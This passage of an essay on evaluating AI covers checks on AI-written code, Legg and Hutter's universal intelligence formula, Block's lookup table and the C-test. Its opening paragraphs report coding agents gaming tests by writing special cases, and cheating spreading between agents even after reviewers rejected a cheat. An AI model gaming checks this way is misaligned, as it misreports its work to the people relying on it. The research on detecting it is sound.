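The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, and developers did not make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But counting reversals misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which did not limit its developers' AI budgets.

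AI reviewers can do some of the reviewing, at least when it involves detecting cheats. Zhong and colleagues found that language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. An AI reviewer in one of Vaid's experiments did better, approving just one of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it there cheated anyway. In another experiment, where the record did not label submissions as accepted or rejected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to two after a second warning. Detecting a deliberate special case is probably easier than noticing an honest omission like the one in the seaborn patch, so AI reviewers may be less successful with ordinary faults than with cheats.

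### How much better tests and review can repair

For benchmarks, much of the evidence suggests that these failures come from poor test sets and can be fixed with hidden tests, mutation testing and review. Hidden tests remove most opportunities to cheat, and SWE-ABS shows that machines can find many of the tests that people forgot. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks benchmark publishers to also release an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

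*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) builds several of these repairs into a new benchmark. Practising engineers wrote its 100 tasks specifically for the benchmark, and 76 remain private. The graders award partial credit but include conditions based on what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Pigott checked that every grader gives full marks to the reference solution and none to unchanged code. Nearly half of the tasks also come with lazy or deliberately deceptive patches that the grader must classify correctly, which is close to mutation testing of the grader.

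In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, ahead of three models between 32% and 34%. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so these scores do not mean that models have become worse since they passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs.

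The same repairs are harder to apply to everyday work. UTBoost and SWE-ABS both depend on a gold patch, which exists only because a person has already solved the problem. Without one, a team can still use mutation testing to find gaps in its tests, but not to check whether the expected answers are right. As with specifications, letting one model write both the program and the tests is risky, because the tests may detect every mutant even though the program does the wrong thing. Somebody who understands the request has to check at least the tests. A benchmark's author can spend days on this for one task, because the same tests are used for every model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer was submitting 44 changes a month by April 2026, each with its own requirements to check.

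## Legg and Hutter's formula: why intelligence is hard to specify completely

Anyone checking AI-written code has to work out what counts as correct for each change. Evaluators of board-game programs don't have to do this, because the rules settle it. In noughts and crosses, they can prove that a program never loses by following its moves through every branch of the game. The Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer used a great deal of computing to solve draughts in a similar sense, and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

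In a 2014 lecture, Hernández-Orallo used such games to show when inspecting code works. The task must have a definably correct or optimal answer, and the code must be simple enough to analyse. An evaluator can then demand a perfect solution and compare programs by the time and memory they need. Even in games, some results hold only against a known opponent, so the evaluator has to analyse the opponent's algorithm too. Many AI systems combine several techniques and act partly at random, and their designers tolerate some errors. Hernández-Orallo therefore thought that behavioural tests replace inspection as systems grow more complex.

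A system's success in a behavioural test of a single task may reflect its designers' intelligence more than its own. Hernández-Orallo thought it fair to say that Deep Blue's designers, helped by a powerful computer, had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They had built the knowledge of chess into the machine, so its victory was mostly evidence of their intelligence. To measure a system's own intelligence, a tester would need tasks that its designers had not prepared it for, and someone would have to define the full range of those tasks.

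### A definition that covers every task

The best-known attempt to do this is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then translated each part of that phrase into mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

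The score is $\Upsilon$, the Greek capital upsilon. The agent, $\pi$, can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history. The reward is a number the agent receives that measures how well it is doing, so nobody has to explain the goal in words.

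$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Otherwise they would have had to decide how much an early reward is worth compared with a late one. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. When the total is capped, each environment's definition includes the timing of its rewards, so no separate rule for weighting early and late rewards is necessary.

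$E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. They may involve chance, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight.

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program length, so simpler environments count for more.

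This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason this way to do well on average, even if they sometimes fail. They deliberately weighted environments by complexity rather than difficulty. An intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

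The result is an average-case score of the kind Hernández-Orallo described, with $E$ as the set of tasks and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as the weight of each task $\mu$. The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule it out, because they assume a weighting that does not favour simple problems.

### Two agents in three environments

Suppose that only three environments exist. In the first two, the agent presses a left or a right button in each round.

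- Steady pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, whenever the agent presses left. Its shortest program has 2 bits.
- Alternating, adapted from an example by Legg and Hutter, pays nothing in the first round. After that it pays 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, whenever the agent presses a different button from the round before. Its shortest program has 3 bits.
- Chess pays 1 for winning a game of chess. Its shortest program has 10 bits.

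Real programs would be much longer, but adding the same number of bits to all three would not change the ranking.

One agent is a simple learner that loses at chess. It starts with a random button, repeats any press that earns a reward and switches buttons after any press that does not. The other agent is a chess program that always wins but presses buttons at random.

In Steady, the chess program's expected reward is half of the total. The learner has an even chance of the first payment and gets all the later ones, so its expected reward is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. In Alternating, the chess program's expected reward is again 1/2. The learner switches after the unpaid first round and earns 1/2, repeats that press and earns nothing, then switches again. It therefore collects every other payment, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3.

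| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| Score $\Upsilon$ | | | 0.271 | 0.188 |

The learner scores higher, as Legg and Hutter intended. They expected Deep Blue to score very low, because chess is one complex environment among many and the machine could do nothing else. They also described a series of simple agents, each with a longer memory or more foresight than the last, and argued that the formula ranks them in the order one would expect.

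AIXI, a hypothetical agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

### Why nobody can check a system against the formula

No program can calculate $K$ in general. If one could, it could be used in a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long. But it prints the string, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. A short program for an environment gives an upper limit on its complexity, but it is usually impossible to show that no shorter program exists. The exact weights in the formula therefore cannot be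 calculated. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, add that the formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the rounds in each.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also objected that the formula gives most of the weight to a few simple environments. They estimated that about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have some 95% of the total. The number depends on the reference machine, which may have no environments that simple. But the total weight is finite, so on any machine a finite set of environments has 95% of it, and all the more complex environments share the rest. They compared an agent that solves every environment below 20 bits and none above with one that does reasonably well at every level of complexity. The formula could easily give the first agent the higher score, and they doubted that it is the more intelligent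 of the two.

Complex environments may also test little. In one with two buttons, the only demanding part might be reachable only through a particular sequence of 20 presses. An agent pressing at random has about one chance in a million of finding it, so the environment looks simple to nearly every agent.

The choice of reference machine causes the deepest difficulty. Suppose a new machine treats any program beginning with 0 as a description of chess, and any program beginning with 1 as an instruction to run the remaining bits on the old machine. Chess now takes 1 bit, Steady 3 and Alternating 4, so their weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The chess program now scores 0.594 and the learner 0.135, so their ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

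For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. According to the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that compression and prediction therefore work with any machine, because a different choice adds at most a fixed number of errors. It also states that no such theorem can exist for AIXI. In the formula for $\Upsilon$, the constant is in the exponent, so shortening the program for chess by nine bits multiplies its weight by 512.

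Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. An AIXI built on one machine scores almost zero on some other machine, where other agents score almost 1. One of their constructions gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending mostly on its first action.

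Another construction makes AIXI behave stupidly. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that starts with this belief follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never learns that departing from the policy would not end its rewards. Hutter had helped to invent the intelligence score, but he and Leike concluded that it is "entirely subjective".

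### The defenders' replies

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter also call their own harmful machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller looked for one by studying how easily universal machines simulate each other, and found that the stable distribution he needed does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can imitate with a short program, but this still requires choosing the standard machine.

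Such a rule would also have to be strict. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs can make the agent in the last construction keep its policy unless the agent expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward. Still, their theorems show what a badly chosen machine can do. Two ordinary programming languages might well rank capable systems in the same order, though nobody has proved that they would.

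Legg and Hutter answer the complaint that $K$ is uncomputable by saying that they offered a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians look for many common ones. If passing those checks were the definition, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all and call it random. This is a good reason to keep the definition separate from the test, and the coding agents that wrote special cases to satisfy faulty tests make it stronger. But Legg and Hutter's reply also means that an evaluator still needs something else to check a real system against.

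Legg and Hutter sketched what that might be. A tester could generate random programs that describe environments, run the agent in each and weight the results by program length. To replace $K$ they suggested a measure by Leonid Levin, $Kt$, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,l(p) + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(p)\,\}$$

Here $p$ ranges over the programs that produce $x$, and $l(p)$ is the length of $p$. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps has a score of about 40, while a 30-bit program that takes 16 steps has a score of 34. Unlike $K$, this measure is computable, because once a search has found a program with a score of 34, it only has to try programs shorter than 34 bits, each for a limited number of steps. Hernández-Orallo had already used $Kt$ to set the difficulty of questions in his C-test.

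Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then designed an "anytime" test, which an evaluator can stop at any moment for a rough score or continue for a better one. It adjusts the complexity of the environments to the agent's results and gives complex environments more influence than the original formula does. The environments must also react at once and distinguish good agents from bad ones. Legg and Joel Veness published another approximation in 2013. These proposals make measurement feasible, but each still depends on the choice of machine and environments.

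The computer scientist Pei Wang objects to scoring performance at all in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In his view, the ability to solve problems is skill, and intelligence is closer to the rate at which skill grows with experience. Legg and Hutter can answer that agents usually have to learn in order to earn rewards, as the learner does in Steady. But an agent that always presses left, and cannot learn anything, earns the full reward there and scores higher than the learner. Built-in habits like this should help less over a very wide range of environments, but the formula gives the simplest environments heavy weight, which limits the reduction.

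Wang also counts coping with limited time and knowledge as part of intelligence, while Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. No measurement can settle this disagreement about what "intelligence" should mean. Wang concludes that each test adds some evidence but none can be decisive.

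### Specifying one task at a time

Sifakis avoids a general definition. In his framework, a system $S$ operates in a context $C$, such as a road network, receives an input $x$ and produces an output $y = C[S](x)$. A success criterion $P(x,y)$ is true if $y$ is acceptable for $x$. A generator supplies test cases, and an oracle decides whether $P$ holds for each.

The "replacement test" then compares two systems. System $S_1$ can replace $S_2$ if it succeeds in every case where $S_2$ does:

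$$\forall t:\quad P(t, C[S_2](t)) \Rightarrow P(t, C[S_1](t))$$

The Turing test is a special case of the replacement test in which $S_2$ is a person, $S_1$ is a machine, and a judge applies $P$ to a typed conversation. The replacement test also covers driving, or any other job with a success criterion.

Taken literally, this condition is very strict. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would, but some drove past stopped school buses. If a careful driver would have stopped in even one of those cases, the cars fail the test, however many crashes they avoid elsewhere. In practice, Sifakis looks to statistical methods that estimate how often a system succeeds.

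$P$ is easy to write for a traffic rule. The input is a driving scenario, with each vehicle's starting position, speed and destination, and the output is a record of the vehicles' movements. Let $s_t$ be the position of the front of the car at time $t$ and $L$ the position of the stop line. The car obeys a red light if there is no $t$ at which the light is red and $s_{t-1} < L \le s_t$. A program can check this for every recorded journey, and two people who run it will get the same verdict. According to Sifakis, there is no method for choosing scenarios that adequately represent real roads.

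For a classifier that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, nobody can write $P$ as a formula, but people agree on the answers and can act as the oracle. For a language model in open conversation, Sifakis thinks rigorous testing is almost impossible. Nobody has stated precisely how a good answer relates to a question. If someone asks for comforting words after a funeral, many replies are good, and judges may disagree about which ones. Nobody knows how to choose a set of questions that covers a natural language, either. Sifakis's table of examples lists ChatGPT with a human oracle, subjective criteria and "no objective evidence" as the result.

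Evaluators have since avoided part of this problem by choosing tasks for which someone can write $P$. Sifakis had allowed for this exception by excluding language restricted to subsets with a rigorous meaning. In benchmarks of verified programming, a proof checker is the oracle. In SWE-bench, $P$ is true if a patch passes the project's tests. Some wrong patches have passed, which shows that such a criterion can be far from what people want.

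Subjective judgement is also less of an obstacle than he suggests, because evaluators can measure how much judges disagree. METR did this when it adjusted the models' scores for the maintainers' inconsistency. Such results are noisy but objective enough for another team to repeat the study and compare findings.

His doubt about coverage is harder to answer. Nobody knows how well SWE-bench's 12 Python projects represent programming in general, let alone conversation. A company could build an operational profile from the questions its users ask, but the sample would contain few of the rare requests that might matter most.

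### Block's lookup table

Even with a perfect success criterion, passing every test might not establish intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far.

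The machine would give a sensible reply to anything a judge could type within the hour. Yet Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compared it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, so by definition no behavioural test can be enough.

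Sifakis makes the related point that, for finite conversation, a machine could store $P$ itself as a table of questions and answers. He thinks tasks with physical inputs escape this problem because they have infinitely many possible cases. Block had argued that they don't, because senses have limited precision and an engineer could round every input finely enough to leave behaviour unchanged. Any fixed period would then allow only finitely many sequences of inputs, so a robot could in principle look up its actions too.

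An obvious objection is that the table could never exist. Block considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers the objection by saying that a definition of intelligence must hold for any logically possible machine. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) summarises a response by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They argue that Turing never offered a definition and needed only the claim that machines that pass the test in the actual world think, which Block's example does not contradict.

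David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed also requiring the program to be reasonably small, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. This excludes the table, but it is a condition on the inside of the machine. Block had already said that a similar amendment conceded his point.

McDermott disputes the assumption that a lookup table must be unintelligent. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind and converses intelligently. Programmers often speed up a slow calculation by computing the results in advance and storing them. An automatic tool could in principle do this to the whole program, for every possible hour of conversation, without any person composing a reply. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott sees no reason to attribute mental states to only one of them. Block could reply that the thinking took place while the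 tool was filling in the table, and that the table only replays it. McDermott's argument shows that being a lookup table is not enough to rule out intelligence, though it does not prove that the table is intelligent.

Legg and Hutter are not troubled by the example, because they are content to give a high score to any agent that succeeds across a huge range of environments, even if it uses a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter later proved that a table of AIXI's actions can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if it covers enough opening rounds, because later rewards count for very little. Someone who wants to know what a system can do may reasonably accept such a score, but it doesn't show how the system will behave outside the tested range, since a table that covers only the first hour of a conversation has no entries for the second.

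Real systems can hold small tables of this kind, such as the SWE-bench fixes that some models had memorised. Testers can expose a partial table by asking new questions. If stored answers cover 90% of the questions a tester might draw at random, and the system fails all the others, its chance of answering 100 in a row correctly is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000.

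## The C-test: a battery that starts from one basic ability and adds others

A computer can generate an endless supply of new test questions, as long as the tester also knows each question's answer and difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built a test of this kind in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter published their formula. They chose one basic ability that they could define exactly, finding the rule behind a series of letters, rather than trying to specify intelligence as a whole. They called it the C-test, with C for comprehension. Two years later, Hernández-Orallo proposed adding exercises for other abilities.

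In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalls what he wanted from an intelligence test at that time. It should give graded scores instead of a pass or fail, and score several abilities separately. It should treat intelligence as a kind of information processing and not take human performance as the standard. Its users should also know what they are measuring. The Turing test meets hardly any of these conditions, because the judge only decides whether a machine can pass for a person.

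### Letter series with a known difficulty

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives three examples from the test. The easiest, with a difficulty $h$ of 9, is a, d, g, j. It moves forward three letters at a time, so the next letter is m.

The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12, because it alternates between two simpler series. One, a, z, y, x, runs backwards through the alphabet, and the other, a, c, e, skips every other letter and continues with g. The hardest example, at 14, is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d. It divides into the blocks c-a-b, d-b-c-c and e-c-d. Each letter advances by one from block to block, and the last letter of the block appears once, then twice, then three times, so two more d's follow. According to Legg and Hutter, the test also has "abduction" problems, in which the missing letter is inside the series.

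A computer made the items by running short programs in a very simple programming language and recording the letters they printed. It went through the possible programs systematically, so it could find the shortest one that produces each series. The difficulty $h$ is Levin's $Kt$, which combines a program's length with its running time.

This is a sensible measure of difficulty because of a search method that Levin also invented. The method tries all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more computing time. It finds a program $p$ that is $l(p)$ bits long and runs for $\tau(p)$ steps after at most about $2^{l(p)} \cdot \tau(p)$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is

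$$\log_2\left(2^{l(p)} \cdot \tau(p)\right) = l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)$$

The right-hand side is the quantity that $Kt$ minimises. For example, finding a 10-bit program that runs for 16 steps takes about 16,000 steps, and its $Kt$ is 14. Each further bit doubles the number of search steps. The C-test's scale is coarser because $h$ is "basically the number of instructions" in the shortest program (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*). Each extra instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by the number of different instructions in the language.

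A tester can therefore state an item's difficulty before anyone has tried it. Ordinary test makers need a suitable group of people to try a question, and they judge its difficulty by counting how many get it right.

### One defensible answer

Any series has many possible continuations, but most, such as 58 after 2, 4, 6, 8, need a much longer rule than the obvious one. A series is a bad test item if two rules of similar length give different next terms. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. One rule is to print the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, so the next letter is c. Another is to print a once and every later letter twice, so the next letter is d. Because both rules are short, the C-test rejects the series.

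Showing more letters usually solves the problem. If the series were a, b, b, c, c, c, the second rule would no longer fit. A rule with exceptions, such as "each letter twice, except a once and c three times", would still fit, but exceptions make a rule longer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that the test also requires a rule to account for every letter shown.

The C-test therefore has an oracle without needing a human judge. The computer has the right answer because it generated the series, and it has checked that no rival rule of similar length gives a different one. The choice of programming language still affects which rule counts as shortest, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the test's designers reduced this problem without solving it.

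### From answers to a score

At each difficulty the test has $N$ series, chosen at random. The hit ratio is the share of them that the subject $\pi$ continues correctly, and the overall score is a weighted sum:

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^{e} \cdot \mathrm{HitRatio}(\pi, h)$$

The evaluator chooses the exponent $e$. An exponent of 0 weights all difficulties equally, and a larger one gives harder items more weight. Suppose a test has items at only two difficulties, $h=9$ and $h=14$. Subject A gets 90% of the easier items and 10% of the harder ones right, while subject B gets 60% and 40%. With $e=0$, they tie at 1.0. With $e=1$, A scores $9 \times 0.9 + 14 \times 0.1 = 9.5$ and B scores $9 \times 0.6 + 14 \times 0.4 = 11.0$.

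If the weights were $2^{-h}$, which is closer to what Legg and Hutter do, an item of difficulty 9 would count 32 times as much as one of difficulty 14, and A would score 47% more than B. There is no theorem that establishes which of these results is right. Publishing the hit ratio at every difficulty as a curve is therefore more informative, because it shows that A is more reliable on easy series and B does better on hard ones.

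Some researchers thought Legg and Hutter's formula generalised the C-test from letter series to interactive environments. Hernández-Orallo disputed this in 2015. In a letter series, the program that generates the task is also the rule that the subject has to find, so one number measures the complexity of both. In an interactive environment, the program and the rule can differ greatly in complexity, since a complex environment can be easy.

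He therefore proposed measuring the difficulty of a task by the length of the simplest agent that does it acceptably well:

$$\hbar(\mu) = \min\{\,L(\pi) : \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)] \ge 1-\epsilon\,\}$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the length of the agent's program in bits, $R$ is the agent's result on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is how far $R$ may fall below a perfect result. An environment that rewards everything has very low difficulty, even if it is complex, and one that rewards nothing has infinite difficulty.

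Under this definition, an agent whose program has 80 bits cannot succeed at any task with a difficulty above 80, because its success would mean that the task's difficulty was at most 80. Its curve of results must therefore fall to zero, so an evaluator can add up the results at all difficulties without choosing weights. This guarantee no longer holds if difficulty also counts running time, as $Kt$ does, unless the test limits the number of steps. It is also of little use for a neural network with billions of parameters. Hernández-Orallo thought a maximum difficulty of 200 would be more than enough in practice, and such a network's program is vastly longer than 200 bits.

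### What happened when people took the test

The designers gave the C-test to people, using items with difficulty $h$ from 7 to 14. Items easier than these looked trivial, and the designers themselves found harder ones very challenging. People did worse as $h$ rose, and those who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on an IQ test.

These results are preliminary, as Hernández-Orallo himself has said. He and Dowe reported a "high correlation" with IQ in 2010, but in 2012 they referred to "an amateur experimentation procedure" and gave neither the number of people nor the size of the correlation. *C-tests revisited* also reports that people got very few items right from difficulty 8 upwards, which is puzzling because the seemingly easy series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9.

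The fall in scores is some evidence that the computed difficulty matches what people find hard. The correlation with IQ is weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence, because scores on many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede. Psychologists have studied this pattern for over a century.

### Factor analysis, from Spearman to Thurstone

The English psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He explained this by a single general factor, $g$. In his model, a person's score on each test is a multiple of that person's $g$ plus something specific to the test. The multiple is the test's loading, $\lambda$, which is also its correlation with $g$. If scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is then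 the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Nobody can observe $g$ directly, but we can calculate the loadings from the correlations between tests. Suppose three tests have the correlations $r_{12}=0.72$, $r_{13}=0.54$ and $r_{23}=0.48$. Then $\lambda_1^2 = r_{12}r_{13}/r_{23} = 0.81$, so the first test has a loading of 0.9. The other two loadings are 0.8 and 0.6.

With four tests, we can check whether a single factor explains the scores. The one-factor model implies that $r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24}$, because both sides are the product of all four loadings. If tests 1 and 2 are verbal and tests 3 and 4 are spatial, the correlation might be 0.6 within each pair but only 0.2 between a verbal test and a spatial one. The left side is then 0.36 and the right side 0.04, so one factor cannot explain these scores. Two factors, one verbal and one spatial, can explain them if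 their correlation with each other is one third. That correlation may reflect a more general factor.

In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), the Chicago psychologists Louis and Thelma Thurstone found such a structure in the results of sixty tests given to eighth-grade pupils. These results, together with their earlier studies, convinced them that six "primary mental abilities" were clearly established: verbal comprehension, word fluency, space, number, memory and induction. They also found a general factor behind these abilities and thought it might be Spearman's.

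Tests that look alike can measure different abilities. Two of the Thurstones' tests were about synonyms. The one in which children picked a word's synonym from a printed list had a loading of 0.68 on verbal comprehension and almost none on word fluency. The one in which they wrote down three synonyms for an easy word had a loading of 0.51 on word fluency and almost none on verbal comprehension.

The Thurstones objected to summarising a child by a single number because two children with the same average can be very different. They wanted to give every child a profile of six scores, each based on three tests. Anyone who needed an average could still calculate it from the profile. Hernández-Orallo meant this kind of separate scoring when he called for a "factorial" test of machines in 2000.

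### Why induction comes first

The Thurstones' results support starting with letter series, at least for people. They found the inductive factor in number and letter series, and among the eighth-graders it correlated more strongly with the general factor than any other primary ability did. However, their induction tests measured induction less cleanly than their verbal and spatial tests measured verbal and spatial ability.

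Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report another argument for induction. To find a rule, a subject must remember the evidence, compare it with possible rules and deduce what each rule implies, so a test of induction also draws on memory and deduction. An argument against relying on induction is that some people whom everyone considers intelligent excel only at particular abilities. A letter series also stays the same whatever the subject does, so a subject can do well on it without planning or deciding what to look at.

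A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the exercises depend on other abilities. Someone who fails to continue c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d may have missed the rule or lost count of the repetitions. Separate memory exercises would help distinguish the two, which is a practical reason to add other factors to the battery.

*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) mentions deduction and analogy among the abilities in Hernández-Orallo's extension of the C-test. He wanted to define each ability mathematically and generate exercises from the definition, as he had done for induction, whereas the Thurstones inferred abilities from the scores of a population. Defining an ability this way makes it clear what an exercise demands, but it doesn't show that the ability is separate from the others.

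Deduction illustrates the difference. The Thurstones once listed a deductive factor too, but they dropped it because repeated studies did not confirm it. They warned against adding a factor just because someone has a name for it. Later psychologists have found many more factors than six. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* puts the number at roughly 8 to 10 broad factors and about 80 narrower ones.

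### A small battery

Suppose a tester wants to measure induction, memory, deduction and planning in one game about opening a safe. The player continues a letter series to find the first part of the code and has to remember a string of digits for the rest. The player must also follow a chain of if-then rules to work out which key to use, and plan a route through a maze to fetch it. Each demand has three levels, which the tester can determine from the exercise itself: the series has an $h$ of 8, 10 or 12; the string has 2, 5 or 8 digits; the chain has 1, 3 or 5 rules; and the route has 2, 6 or 10 moves.

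The simplest battery tests one ability at a time, without the other demands. Testing four abilities at three levels takes 12 kinds of exercise. The results form a profile, and each failure can be traced to one ability. But a player may handle every demand separately and still fail when two occur together, for example because following a long chain of rules makes it forget the digits.

Testing every combination of levels would take $3^4 = 81$ kinds of exercise. Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and their usual compromise is combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few settings at a time. In its most common form it covers every pair. There are six pairs of abilities here, with nine combinations of levels each, which makes 54 combinations. One exercise contains six of them, so at least nine exercises are necessary, and nine are enough:

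| Exercise | Series difficulty | Digits | Rules | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

A player that cannot combine 8 digits with 5 rules fails exercise 3. That exercise also has the longest route, so the tester has to run a follow-up with 8 digits, 5 rules and only 2 moves. If the player still fails, the length of the route did not cause the failure.

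Testing every pair of conditions is enough when no failure depends on more than two conditions at once. The binary search fault depended on two, a very long array and a key near the end. Tests covering every pair of array length and key position would have found it, but only if the tester had included a length above a billion, because combinatorial testing covers only the values the tester chooses.

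If a player fails only when the series is at 12 and there are 8 digits and 5 rules, the nine exercises miss the problem, because none of them has all three. They contain only 36 of the 108 combinations of three levels. Trying some of the remaining 72 exercises at random is inefficient. Only three of them would reveal the problem, so the tester would need to run 45 for a 95% chance of including one. A planned set of 27 exercises covers every combination of three levels.

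A reasonable tester would run the 12 single-ability exercises first, because failures on combined exercises are hard to interpret without them, and then the nine that combine two abilities. Each kind of exercise needs several versions. Even ten give only a rough estimate, since a player that solves six of them has a hit ratio with a standard error of about 0.15. With ten versions of each, the single-ability and pair exercises total 210, compared with 810 for every combination. A tester who already has a collection of questions can instead rate the abilities each one demands, as with the more recent ADeLe scales.

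### A small program with an average IQ

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested giving IQ tests to Watson, an IBM program that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but doubted that anyone would soon take up the challenge. Pritika Sanghi, an undergraduate in Australia, had already written a program of about 960 lines to take IQ tests as a student project. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes it.

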